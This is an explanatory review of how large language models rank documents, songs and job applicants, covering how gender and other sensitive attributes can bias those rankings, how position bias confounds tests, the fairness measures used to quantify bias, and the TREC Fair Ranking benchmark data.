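# Gender and Other Sensitive-Attribute Bias in Rankings Made by Large Language Models

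## How language models rank, and where a sensitive attribute can enter

Companies now use large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rank search results, songs, films and job applicants. A ranking is biased when a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race, age or origin, changes the order even though it is irrelevant to the request. Most people look only at the first few entries, so a shift of a few places can decide whose article gets read or who gets an interview.

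Ranking with LLMs is a recent practice. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, a method of prompting a chatbot to sort search results, and showed that GPT-4 could outperform models trained specifically for the task. The same paper advised against using LLMs to rank job candidates or products, because racial, geographical or gender bias might affect the order. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes how vendors of hiring software have since built LLMs into tools that match and assess applicants.

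### From a request to a list

*Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Wikipedia editor who searches for "Agriculture" to find articles that need work. The candidates include biographies of Hana Meisel, a female agronomist; Thomas Giles, a male pastoralist; and Theodor Bergmann, a male agronomist.

An LLM is too slow to read all of Wikipedia for every search, so a faster program first retrieves candidates, typically about a hundred, in a rough order. This program may be BM25, an older formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, or an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the query's. The LLM then acts as a reranker, reading the query and the candidates and putting the candidates in a new order. The editor sees the top of that list. In the illustration,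 the model moves both men above Meisel, though one of them is not an agronomist. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes an answer from the top few documents.

A reranker can only reorder what it receives, so if the first retrieval misses Meisel's article, no later step can recover it. Reordering still affects what people do. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a live trial in April and May 2026 in which an LLM's reordering raised the rate of clicks on properties by 5.3%.

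Researchers grade a ranked list against relevance labels, which mark the items that answer the query. Precision at k is the share of relevant items among the first k, whatever their order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) accounts for order. A relevant item earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.43 in fourth, and nDCG is the total divided by the best possible total, which gives a score between 0 and 1. If two of four items are relevant, precision at 4 is 0.5 in any order, but nDCG falls from 1 when those two are at the top to 0.57 when they are at the bottom.

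The usual version, nDCG@10, covers the first ten places. On a standard set of 43 web queries, BM25 alone scores 0.51, while GPT-4 scores 0.76 when it reorders the same hundred passages. Neither measure accounts for who the items are about. A list that places every man above every woman can score a perfect 1 if all of them are equally relevant.

### Three ways to ask

Pointwise ranking scores each item alone. A prompt might read, "Is this article relevant to the search 'Agriculture'? Answer yes or no." The program uses the model's probability for "yes" as the item's score and sorts the items by score. Spotify researchers Petrov, Schüldt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fusion of Semantic and Behavioural Signals for LLM Reranking*, describe a small model for music and podcast search that works this way, with "Y" and "N" as the possible answers. The method's weakness is that scores from separate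 prompts have to be comparable, which requires calibration. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, argue that calibration is hard to achieve and unnecessary for ranking.

Their alternative, pairwise ranking, compares two items at a time: "Which article is more relevant to 'Agriculture', A or B?" Qin and colleagues ask each question twice, swapping the articles the second time, and count a win only if both answers pick the same article. Contradictory answers count as a tie. An article gets one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the articles are ranked by total points. A hundred articles make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls to the model, so variants that need fewer calls use a sorting algorithm that skips most of the comparisons.

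Listwise ranking, the RankGPT method, puts many items into one prompt, such as "Rank these articles by relevance to 'Agriculture': [1] … [2] … [3] …" The model returns something like [2] > [3] > [1]. One call can compare twenty candidates, but more can go wrong. Models in 2023 often left items out, repeated them or refused the task. The usual fix is to fall back on the order from the first retrieval, which preserves any bias in that order.

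### Lists too long for one prompt

As of late 2026, LLM rerankers still cannot reliably order hundreds of documents in a single listwise prompt, partly because performance degrades as the prompt grows (Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues, *Deal With It*, 2026). According to *ResRank* (2026), which summarises earlier work, models fine-tuned to rank the full list can do better than models that rank it in pieces, while models without that training do much worse.

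The common solution is the sliding window. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* illustrates it with eight passages, a window of four and a step of two. The model first ranks passages 5 to 8. The window then moves up two places, and the model ranks the best two from that group with passages 3 and 4. The window moves up again, and the model ranks the best two from the second group with passages 1 and 2. For a hundred candidates, the usual setting is a window of twenty and a step of ten, which takes nine calls that have to run one after another.

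If the model's ordering has a slight bias against a group, this procedure can expose members who start low to that bias more often. A candidate that the retriever ranked 15th goes through two windows, while one ranked 95th has to finish in the upper half of nine windows in a row to reach the top ten.

Newer schedules need fewer sequential model calls. Clavié and colleagues assign the hundred candidates in rotation to five groups of twenty, have the model rank the groups in parallel, and send the top four from each to a final call. Averaged over six models, this method's nDCG@10 was within 0.001 of that of the best competing schedules.

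### Recommenders and job applicants

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats recommendation as conditional ranking, in which the model receives a record of the user's past interactions, followed by a set of candidates that another system has picked for it to rank. A prompt can also leave out the candidates ("I liked these films; recommend ten more"). The model then writes the list from what it learned in training and isn't limited to items retrieved beforehand.

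In practice, search and recommendation overlap. Petrov and colleagues describe a prompt that combines the query with the user's country and recent listening. It also includes the candidate item's title and popularity, and a rough grade for how often that item was a successful result for the same search in the same country.

In hiring, the items being ranked are people. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that a single "AI match score" can hide quite different decisions, such as finding candidates for a recruiter, checking them against stated requirements or predicting who will respond. The form of the judgment also varies. Roy and colleagues asked four models to judge the same résumés in six ways: shortlist or reject, grade from 1 to 5, score from 0 to 100, complete a checklist of qualifications, choose between two candidates, and rank four.

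A tester who sees only a model's shortlist can miss changes in its scores. For one software job, a model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted the applicant every time. An effect of gender on the score could go unnoticed in the same way.

Prompts that compare applicants look much like prompts that compare documents. *ConFit v3* (2026) prompts the model to summarise the job description, compare the résumés and return an order in the form [X] > [Y] > [Z]. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) has the model answer "first" or "second", or abstain. Some matching systems use no ranking prompt. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examines one in which an LLM puts résumés and job adverts into a standard structure, an embedding model turns them into numbers,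 and the closeness of those numbers determines the order.

### How an attribute gets in

The plainest way for a sensitive attribute to enter is a direct statement, as when a user mentions that she is a woman or the operator's instructions describe the audience. Wang and colleagues start from a neutral prompt, with no cue to the attribute, that describes the users as coordinators of a WikiProject (a group of volunteers who look after Wikipedia's articles on one subject). They then insert an attribute into that description. Such a statement can be relevant to the ranking. For example, if the coordinators run a project on women's history, they want Meisel ranked higher.

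A sensitive attribute often enters indirectly, through a name, a pronoun or a social role such as "mother of two". Hiring experiments usually use names because they are easy to swap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) builds pairs of applicants who have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name. Roy and colleagues vary Indian surnames, some of which are associated with legally protected castes and tribes. But a name may also suggest class or region, and the model's output may change for that reason.

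A text can still reveal a sensitive attribute after the name is deleted. An article about Hana Meisel is still about a woman if its title omits her name, and a résumé may mention a women's college or a religious charity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could infer applicants' ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names. *PopResume* (2026) treats résumés that never state the applicant's demographics as the practical case to test.

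A sensitive attribute can also affect rankings through training. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) describes Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which learned from records of male-dominated hiring and marked down résumés containing the word "women". Past bias can also enter less obviously, through training labels. Zhao and Wei note that records of clicks and applications mix up exposure, preference and qualification, so a candidate whom recruiters never saw has no clicks and looks unsuitable in the data.

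Volunteers' choices can also affect which documents count as relevant. The TREC Fair Ranking collection is a set of Wikipedia articles for testing search systems. An article in it counts as relevant if volunteers in a WikiProject have tagged it, so any article they overlooked counts as irrelevant (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*). Rerankers also learn from other models. RankZephyr, which Samuel and colleagues test, learned from rankings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could have picked up any bias in them.

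### Position bias

Position bias is easy to mistake for bias against a group. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) defines it as the influence of the order of candidates in the prompt on the resulting ranking. Researchers test for it by shuffling the candidates, asking again and comparing the rankings. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, did this twenty times per list with three small open models and lists of 25 films or books. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged between 0.58 and 0.70. Two rankings based on the same items and user history therefore disagreed on the order of roughly 15 to 21% of pairs.

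A poor input order can greatly reduce ranking quality. When the RankGPT researchers gave GPT-3.5 a hundred passages in random order instead of BM25's order, nDCG@10 fell from 0.66 to 0.25, half of BM25's own score. Part of the drop probably comes from the sliding window, since a single pass works well only from a decent starting order. Qin and colleagues' full pairwise method, which compares every pair of passages in both orders, scored 0.72 whether it started from BM25's order or the reverse.

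Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, suspect two causes of positional bias. The first is that attention, the part of the architecture that relates words to each other, tends to weaken with distance and to give the earliest words extra weight regardless of their meaning. The second is that relevant passages mostly sat near the top of the lists used for training, so a model can learn to treat an early position as a sign of relevance. Training that spread passages over all positions and reweighted the over-represented ones gave steadier results, but the resulting model did worse than a rival when the relevant passage was in one of the first three positions.

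Which end of the list is favoured varies from test to test. Qiao and colleagues found that late passages were at a disadvantage, but Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Bito and colleagues tested, gave early items fewer top places. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. A tester therefore cannot correct for position by subtracting a fixed amount.

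If a test always shows the man first to a model that favours whichever candidate comes first, the result will look like bias against women, and reversing the order would make it look like bias against men. Wang and colleagues therefore tested every pair in both orders. Results can also depend on whether ties are allowed. In *Beyond the Name*, models that had to choose overwhelmingly picked the first candidate. In comparisons with an Anglo candidate, the other candidate's selection rate was only 0.39 times as high, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the gap disappeared. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found that appearing first in the prompt gave candidates an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured.

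An employer with one interview slot has to choose one candidate, so asking a model for a forced choice can be realistic. Position bias can also harm a group. If the first retrieval step tends to place women's articles low and the reranker gives less weight to articles in low positions, women lose visibility even if the reranker doesn't respond to gender.

### Fair to whom, and in what sense

Wang and colleagues look at both item-side and user-side fairness. Item-side fairness concerns the people or documents in the list, such as whether Meisel gets the same visibility as equally relevant men. User-side fairness concerns the person who asks, such as whether a woman and a man with the same request and the same tastes get equally good results. A system can treat items fairly but not users, or the reverse.

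Fairness can also be defined for groups or for individuals. Measures of group fairness compare totals, such as the attention that women and men receive over the whole list. Samuel and colleagues, for instance, compare each group's visibility with its share of the relevant documents and of the world's population. Counterfactual fairness means that a person's outcome would be the same if only the sensitive attribute were different. Swapping the name on a résumé tests this.

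The two ideas can conflict. For example, three women and three men apply for an engineering job that all of them can do, and a model ranks them by years of unbroken employment. Each of the women has taken time out to raise children, so the men fill the first three places. The ranking passes the counterfactual test because changing the name on any résumé doesn't change the order, but a recruiter who reads only the top three résumés won't see any of the women's.

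The firm could instead alternate women and men, starting with a woman, and keep the model's order within each group. Women and men would then receive much closer to equal attention, but gender would affect each person's place. If the résumé of the woman in third place had a man's name on it, it would drop to last. Which list is fairer depends a good deal on whether unbroken employment matters for the job.

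## Measures of fairness in a ranked list

Researchers measure ranking bias in two main ways. They can add up the attention each group gets in a list, or they can change only the sensitive attribute, rerun the model and measure how much the list changes.

To illustrate the formulas, suppose six equally qualified people apply for a job and a model ranks them Adam, Brian, Carol, David, Emma, Fiona. The order by gender is man, man, woman, man, woman, woman.

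### Exposure

Exposure is the attention an item can expect from its position. The usual weights are the ones that nDCG uses:

exposure at rank r = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

| Rank | Applicant | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adam | 1.00 |
| 2 | Brian | 0.63 |
| 3 | Carol | 0.50 |
| 4 | David | 0.43 |
| 5 | Emma | 0.39 |
| 6 | Fiona | 0.36 |

The men's exposure adds up to 2.06 and the women's to 1.24, so women get 37.6% of the total. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define demographic parity for rankings as equal average exposure across groups. Written as a ratio, this is

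group exposure ratio = women's average exposure / men's average exposure = 0.41 / 0.69 = 0.60

A ratio of 1 means parity. Singh and Joachims state parity as a condition that a ranking meets or fails. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) turns it into a score, but compares the groups' total exposure instead of their average exposure. With three women and three men, the two ratios are the same. With two women and eight men, equal average exposure gives the women a fifth of all exposure, while equal total exposure gives them half.

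No order of the six applicants reaches parity, because first place gets too much exposure. Strict alternation starting with a man gives a ratio of 0.75. The closest ratio is 0.90, with one man first, the three women next and the other two men last (or the same with the genders swapped). Singh and Joachims therefore let the system draw its ranking at random from a set of rankings with chosen probabilities. If half of the recruiters see the original list and half see it with the men's and women's places swapped, both groups get the same exposure on average. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the probabilities that achieve parity with the least loss of ranking quality. In their own example of six applicants, all of similar relevance, parity lowered quality by 0.4%.

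The weights are an assumption about how people read. Under the logarithmic formula, sixth place still gets 36% as much attention as first, which seems high for a busy recruiter. Raj and Ekstrand describe several alternatives. In the geometric model, the reader stops after each item with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, the women's share of exposure in the example falls from 37.6% to 17%, even though the ranking is the same. In the cascade model, the chance of stopping also depends on the relevance of the items already seen. Singh and Joachims note that an experiment on the live system can estimate how much attention each position gets, so a company with its own traffic can do better than either model.

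### Places at the top and the four-fifths rule

If an employer interviews only the top three applicants, the fourth gets no interview. For decisions with a cut-off like this, the simplest measure is a group's share of the top k places. Hiring research more often uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If three men and three women apply, and two of the men and one of the women get interviews, the selection rates are 67% and 33%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.5.

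| Interviews | Women's share of places | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.00 |

The results fluctuate as k changes, so a tester who picks k after seeing the data can make the same ranking look better or worse.

The US four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978. It treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The guidelines allow exceptions, for instance when the numbers are small. With six applicants, swapping Brian and Emma is enough to reverse the finding, because the top three then contains two women and one man, and the men's ratio is 0.5.

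The 0.8 threshold applies to selection rates and has no special meaning for exposure. The alternating order above has an exposure ratio of 0.75, but an employer who interviews the top two or four people selects women and men at the same rate.

*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas. It counts exposure only for items in the top K places but divides by the size of the whole group. For the top three places with logarithmic weights, average exposure is 0.54 for men and 0.17 for women, a ratio of 0.31. The paper's own version calculates exposure from the model's scores instead of the ranks and squares the difference between the groups, so that a model can learn to reduce that difference during training.

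### Attention-weighted rank fairness

A ratio works for two groups but is awkward with more. It also fails when a group is missing. In the top two positions of the example list, the women-to-men exposure ratio is 0 and the men-to-women ratio is infinite.

Attention-Weighted Rank Fairness (AWRF) avoids both problems. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues proposed the measure in 2019, and Raj and Ekstrand later gave it this name. It measures how far the groups' shares of exposure are from a target distribution that the tester chooses. It can handle any number of groups, and an item can belong partly to several, as with a paper whose authors come from different countries.

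The distance function is left open. Samuel and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint:

AWRF = 1 − JS(P, Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(g) log₂[P(g) / M(g)] + ½ Σ Q(g) log₂[Q(g) / M(g)]

Here P(g) is group g's share of exposure, Q(g) is its target share, and M(g) is the average of the two. In the example, P is 62.4% for men and 37.6% for women. With a 50:50 target, the divergence is 0.011 and AWRF is 0.99.

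Some software uses the square root of the divergence, which mathematicians sometimes prefer because it behaves like an ordinary distance. The square root of 0.011 is 0.106, which lowers AWRF to 0.89. The Jensen–Shannon function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root but uses natural logarithms by default, which would make AWRF 0.91. Raj and Ekstrand's own tests use the plain difference between the women's share and the target, which is 0.12 here, and on that scale 0 is the fairest score. Readers can't interpret an AWRF score unless the paper states which version it uses.

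Even then, a score close to 1 may not indicate a fair ranking. If the model had ranked all three men above all three women, the worst possible result for the women, AWRF would still be 0.98 with the divergence and 0.88 with its square root. Logarithmic weights give everyone in a list of six some attention, so the two groups' shares cannot move far from 50:50.

Large numbers of groups have the opposite effect. Samuel and colleagues report AWRF between 0.33 and 0.35 for the top ten results of every reranker they tested. Ten places can't represent many groups in proportion, so these scores are not necessarily as bad as they look beside 0.98. If the target spread exposure evenly over forty groups, a top ten that gave equal exposure to ten different groups would score only 0.45. Scores can rarely be compared unless the systems were tested on the same groups, target and list length.

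### Choosing the target

A 50:50 target seems natural for a list of three women and three men with equal qualifications. Most real lists have at least three possible targets, and these can conflict.

Equal shares give every group the same exposure, regardless of its size. This suits a tester who thinks each group should be equally visible, but a small group's target can be far larger than its share of the items. Raj and Ekstrand used a set of about 2.4 million books, of which about 8% were by women, the protected group. Under equal shares, that 8% should get half of the exposure.

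Population shares follow an outside group, such as the world's inhabitants or everyone in an occupation. Singh and Joachims give the example of an image search for "CEO", where users may expect the pictures to reflect the proportion of women among chief executives. Suppose women are 20% of the people in the six applicants' occupation. Against a target of 80:20, the women's 37.6% is too high, and the same list that looked biased against women now looks biased in their favour. The tester also has to decide which population to use, because the proportion of women may differ between the people who applied, the people who could do the job and the people who live nearby.

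Shares among relevant items tie exposure to merit. Singh and Joachims divide each group's average exposure by its average relevance and compare the results:

merit-adjusted ratio = (men's exposure / men's relevance) / (women's exposure / women's relevance)

In their example, three men with relevance between 0.79 and 0.81 rank above three women with relevance between 0.76 and 0.78. The groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03, yet the ratio is 1.75, so men get 75% more exposure for the same relevance. The case for including merit is clearest when the groups really differ in relevance. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, demographic parity would produce the same ranking as before, and roughly every other position would go to someone unsuitable.

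The objection to fairness definitions based on relevance is that relevance scores can themselves be biased. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's small advantage could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women, a problem they set aside. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, associates such definitions with the worldview "what you see is what you get", in which measured scores reflect people's real qualities. Someone who believes that past discrimination has lowered women's scores would reject a target based on those scores. A related measure, inequity of amortized attention, compares exposure with the relevance the system itself predicts. This is useful when human labels are missing, but a model that underrates women would pass by giving them the low exposure its own scores imply.

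Samuel and colleagues use a target that mixes population shares with shares among relevant items. This limits the influence of each, but the tester must also choose the proportions of the mixture. (The TREC Fair Ranking track, the source of their data, also multiplies AWRF by nDCG to get a single score.) No calculation can settle these questions, because they concern what each group is owed. A tester can at least report results under more than one target, as Raj and Ekstrand did with AWRF.

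The names of the measures are also confusing. Singh and Joachims call their merit-adjusted condition "disparate treatment" and use "disparate impact" for a condition on expected clicks. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact concerns unequal outcomes. *Fairness in Ranking* calls the label "disparate impact" misleading because clicks already depend on relevance. Raj and Ekstrand renamed both measures, arguing that exposure is an impact, not a treatment.

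### How far a list moves

Counterfactual tests compare one list with a second, so they don't require a target distribution. Suppose a recruiting assistant picks and ranks three of six applicants. With a neutral prompt, it returns Adam, Brian, Carol. When the prompt says the recruiter is a woman, it returns Carol, Adam, Emma. When the prompt says the recruiter is a man, it returns Adam, Brian, David.

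*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FaiRLLM, a benchmark that compares ranked lists using three measures of similarity. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no difference.

Jaccard similarity is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either, regardless of order. The neutral list and the female recruiter's list share two people, Adam and Carol, out of four in total, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

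SERP, which the researchers adapted from a measure of misinformation on search pages, gives more weight to shared items near the top. In a list of length K, a shared item at rank r earns K − r + 1 points, and SERP divides the total by the maximum, K(K + 1)/2. Carol earns 3 points for first place in the female recruiter's list and Adam earns 2 for second, while Emma earns none because she isn't in the neutral list. The score is 5/6, or 0.83, and would stay the same if Carol and Adam swapped places.

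PRAG (pairwise ranking accuracy gap) is the share of pairs in the new list that the neutral list puts in the same order. Anyone absent from the neutral list ranks below everyone in it. Carol above Emma and Adam above Emma count, but Carol above Adam does not, since the neutral list has Adam first. PRAG is therefore 2/3, or 0.67.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from research on search engines. It calculates the overlap between the two lists at every depth and takes a weighted average that favours the top:

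RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is the overlap between the first places, A₂ the share of items in common among the first two, and so on. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader continues to the next item. For a short list, one can stop at the last place and rescale so that identical lists score 1. With p at 0.9, the female recruiter's list scores 0.37 against the neutral one, because the two lists have different first items and share only one of their first two.

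| Similarity to the neutral list | Female recruiter | Male recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SERP | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| PRAG | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| RBO (p = 0.9) | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Jaccard and SERP show no difference between the recruiters, but PRAG and RBO show that the woman's list has changed more, because it has a new person in first place.

The choice of measure matters even more for a reranker. If the model has to order all six applicants, every list contains the same six people, so Jaccard and SERP stay at 1 even if the model reverses the order, while PRAG falls to 0 and RBO to 0.32. Jaccard and SERP suit open-ended recommendation, or a shortlist drawn from a larger pool, but they can't detect differences between full rankings of a fixed set.

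SERP and PRAG also depend on which list comes first in the comparison, so *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) calculates each in both directions and keeps the lower score. For the female recruiter, that lowers SERP from 0.83 to 0.67 and PRAG from 0.67 to 0.33.

None of these measures shows why a list changed. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness by setting ChatGPT's temperature, which controls how much its choices vary, to zero. Even without randomness, a harmless change of wording can alter the list. To attribute a change to gender, a tester therefore has to know how much the list changes after an edit that shouldn't matter.

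### Whose list is closest to the neutral one

FaiRLLM doesn't treat every change as unfair. Its authors start from users who keep their gender or race to themselves. If the list such users get closely resembles the one for men, then men who say nothing are well served and women who say nothing are not. Fairness in this sense requires every group's list to be equally similar to the neutral list. Two scores measure departures from it:

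SNSR = highest average similarity − lowest average similarity

SNSV = standard deviation of the groups' average similarities

SNSR stands for sensitive-to-neutral similarity range. SNSV stands for sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance, though its formula is a standard deviation. Higher values of either mean less fairness. With only two groups, SNSV is always half of SNSR, so it adds no information.

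In the recruiter example, SNSR based on Jaccard is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, a perfect score, even though the woman gets a list with two women out of three and the man gets three men. Both lists differ from the neutral list by the same amount, but in opposite directions, and only Adam appears in both. SNSR based on PRAG is 0.33.

SNSR can be 0 whether mentioning gender changes nothing or replaces the whole list. If the model ignores gender, every similarity is 1, so SNSR is 0. If mentioning any gender made the model drop Adam, Brian and Carol and return the other three, every similarity would be 0, and SNSR would still be 0.

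Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, asked three small open models for news and job recommendations, replacing the neutral "this user" with roles that suggest an age, such as "a retired individual". Across models and prompts, SNSR based on Jaccard was between 0.14 and 0.57 for jobs but never exceeded 0.011 for news. The low news scores don't show that the models were almost perfectly fair with news, because the news lists had hardly anything in common with the neutral ones, which left little similarity to vary.

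Part of the problem is that the models wrote their own headlines, and Jaccard counts two headlines as different even if they tell the same story in different words. Rotar and colleagues therefore added BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, and applied it to the items at each position. On the news lists this raised SNSR to between 0.010 and 0.097. But a range of BERTScores still does not show whether the scores are high or low. The simplest remedy is to report the similarities themselves. Zhang and colleagues published the highest and lowest similarity beside each SNSR, but a later paper that quotes only the SNSR omits this information.

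Another solution is to leave out the neutral list and compare the lists for two values of an attribute directly. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fair on the Surface?*, reporting 1 − RBO alongside a measure of changes in the model's hidden states. For the female and male recruiters, 1 − RBO is 0.73, a large shift that SNSR based on Jaccard does not detect. The direct comparison can't show which group the model treats as the default.

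*Bring Your Own Prompts* exempts uses where recommendations may reasonably differ between groups, such as product categories made for one gender. For other cases, *CFaiRLLM* (2024) applies Jaccard and PRAG to how well the recommendations match users' true preferences. The reasoning is that if a woman's list changes after she mentions her gender, but she likes the new films just as much, the change has not clearly harmed her.

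### When opposite biases cancel

*FairEvalLLM* (Deldjoo, 2024) measures the benefit directly, either as whether the list contains something the user is known to like or as how well its order matches the user's preferences. A group's score is the benefit with the attribute in the prompt minus the benefit without it. A positive score suggests better personalisation, and a negative one suggests stereotyping.

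Averaging signed effects can also hide bias, because positive and negative values cancel out. In a hypothetical example from *FairEvalLLM*, stating the user's gender raises the benefit by 0.12 for men and lowers it by 0.15 for women. The average of the two changes is −0.015, which looks like no effect. Deldjoo instead subtracts the women's change from the men's, which gives a gap of 0.27.

Averages over many searches can hide bias in the same way. Suppose the model ranks six equally qualified engineers as in the original example, and six equally qualified nurses with the genders swapped: woman, woman, man, woman, man, man. Women get 37.6% of the exposure among the engineers and 62.4% among the nurses. The gaps from 50% are −12.4 and +12.4 percentage points, which average to zero.

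Averaging the exposure ratios is worse, because it makes the model appear to favour women overall. The women-to-men ratio is 0.60 for engineers and 1.66 for nurses, which gives a mean of 1.13. The mean is skewed because ratios that favour men can only fall between 0 and 1, while ratios that favour women have no upper limit. Raj and Ekstrand use the logarithm of the ratio, which treats both directions alike, but the logarithms here also average to zero.

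If the tester drops the signs before averaging, the average gap is 12.4 points and the bias reappears. AWRF has no sign, so opposite biases cannot cancel when it is averaged over searches. The engineers and the nurses both score 0.99. However, AWRF does not show which group is ahead, and a system that swings from favouring men to favouring women could keep the same score. Rotar and colleagues had a similar problem with their similarity scores, so they counted male and female words in the recommended headlines to find the direction. Reporting a signed gap for each occupation beside an average of the absolute gaps shows both the direction and the size of the bias.

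Cancellation is sometimes acceptable. Singh and Joachims achieve parity by showing a list to half of the recruiters and its mirror image to the other half. This works for a single job, since each applicant gets a fair share of attention over time. Across jobs, however, exposure can also balance in a labour market where men get the engineering interviews and women get the nursing ones. Some measures average exposure over all requests before they compare the groups. One of them, expected exposure disparity, adds up the squares of the groups' average exposure and is lowest when they are equal, so it cannot distinguish these two situations.

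### Do the measures agree?

One order of the six applicants can be fairer by exposure while another is fairer by impact ratio. In the order woman, man, man, man, woman, woman, women get 52.7% of the exposure, which is as close to half as any order allows. But if the employer interviews the top four, three of them are men and the impact ratio is 0.33. In the order man, woman, woman, man, man, woman, women get 45.0% of the exposure, but the top four are two women and two men, so the impact ratio is 1.

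Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, observed that it was unclear whether even basic parity measures all captured the same thing, and built a framework to compare them. Raj and Ekstrand ran many of the existing measures on the same data to check whether they put competing systems in the same order of fairness. They used book recommendations from four algorithms for 5,000 users, with women authors as the protected group. They also used rankings of scholarly articles that research teams had submitted to TREC in 2019 and 2020, with groups based on the economic development of the authors' countries.

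There was no clear consensus among the measures, and those that agreed on one data set often disagreed on another. The pair that agreed most consistently was AWRF with an equal target and expected exposure loss, which compares a system's exposure with that of an ideal system that shuffles equally relevant items. *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022), the version published two years later, came to the same general conclusion but with a different best pair, so even the finding about which measures agree is not very stable. Raj and Ekstrand's slides for the paper name this pair as AWRF and FAIR, a measure that goes down the list and checks at each place whether the protected group is significantly under-represented so far.

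A measure's results also depend on its settings. In the 2022 tests, almost all measures were sensitive to the assumed probability that a reader stops at each item. Changing the length of the list affected FAIR and the ratio measures on the book data but not on the article data. A merit-adjusted ratio based on the logarithm of expected clicks was highly sensitive to nearly every setting. Anyone comparing two papers therefore has to check the weights as well as the name of the measure.

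Missing data also caused problems, because the gender of many authors was unknown and many items had no relevance label. In the 2020 comparison, Raj and Ekstrand dropped a family of measures that compares the groups at every tenth place, partly because it rates a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair. They recommend AWRF for single rankings on practical grounds, because it handles several groups and partial membership, but they don't claim this proves it captures fairness best. They tested conventional recommenders and search entries from 2019 and 2020. The formulas apply equally to lists made by LLMs, but the pattern of agreement may not carry over.

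Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, looks for faults in the measures themselves. The thesis brings together six papers on fairness to items and to users, several of them about individual items instead of groups. She argues that researchers often propose and use a measure without establishing which lists get the best and worst scores, or whether the formula ever divides by zero. One fault she identifies is non-realisability, where no possible list can reach the end of the scale. She analyses this fault for individual items, but group measures can have it too. With the six applicants, a target of 50:50 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, every possible order has an AWRF between 0.984 and 0.9995. The model's list has 0.989, about a third of the way from the worst score to the best.

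## Benchmark tests of document ranking

To apply these measures to a search system, researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of documents and queries with labels for relevance and group. Both main studies of document ranking by LLMs use the Fair Ranking data from TREC (Text REtrieval Conference), a yearly series of search evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards agency.

### The TREC Fair Ranking data

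The 2022 edition of the TREC Fair Ranking Track contains about 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles and 50 test queries. Each query represents a WikiProject and consists of keywords that software extracted from the project's articles (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*). Almost 55,000 articles count as relevant to the average query, so a system can fill its first ten places with relevant articles in many different ways.

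The gender labels come from Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It records a gender for 99.98% of the biographies. About 1.50 million are of men and 0.35 million (19%) are of women. Only 571 are in the third category, which covers all other gender identities. The remaining 4.6 million articles are labeled "unknown", nearly always because they aren't about a person.

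Geographic data is less complete. One label gives the region of the article's subject, also from Wikidata, where only 74% of people have a recorded country of citizenship. Another gives the region of the article's sources, and software infers it mainly from their web addresses and publishers. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that this second label is much more likely to contain errors.

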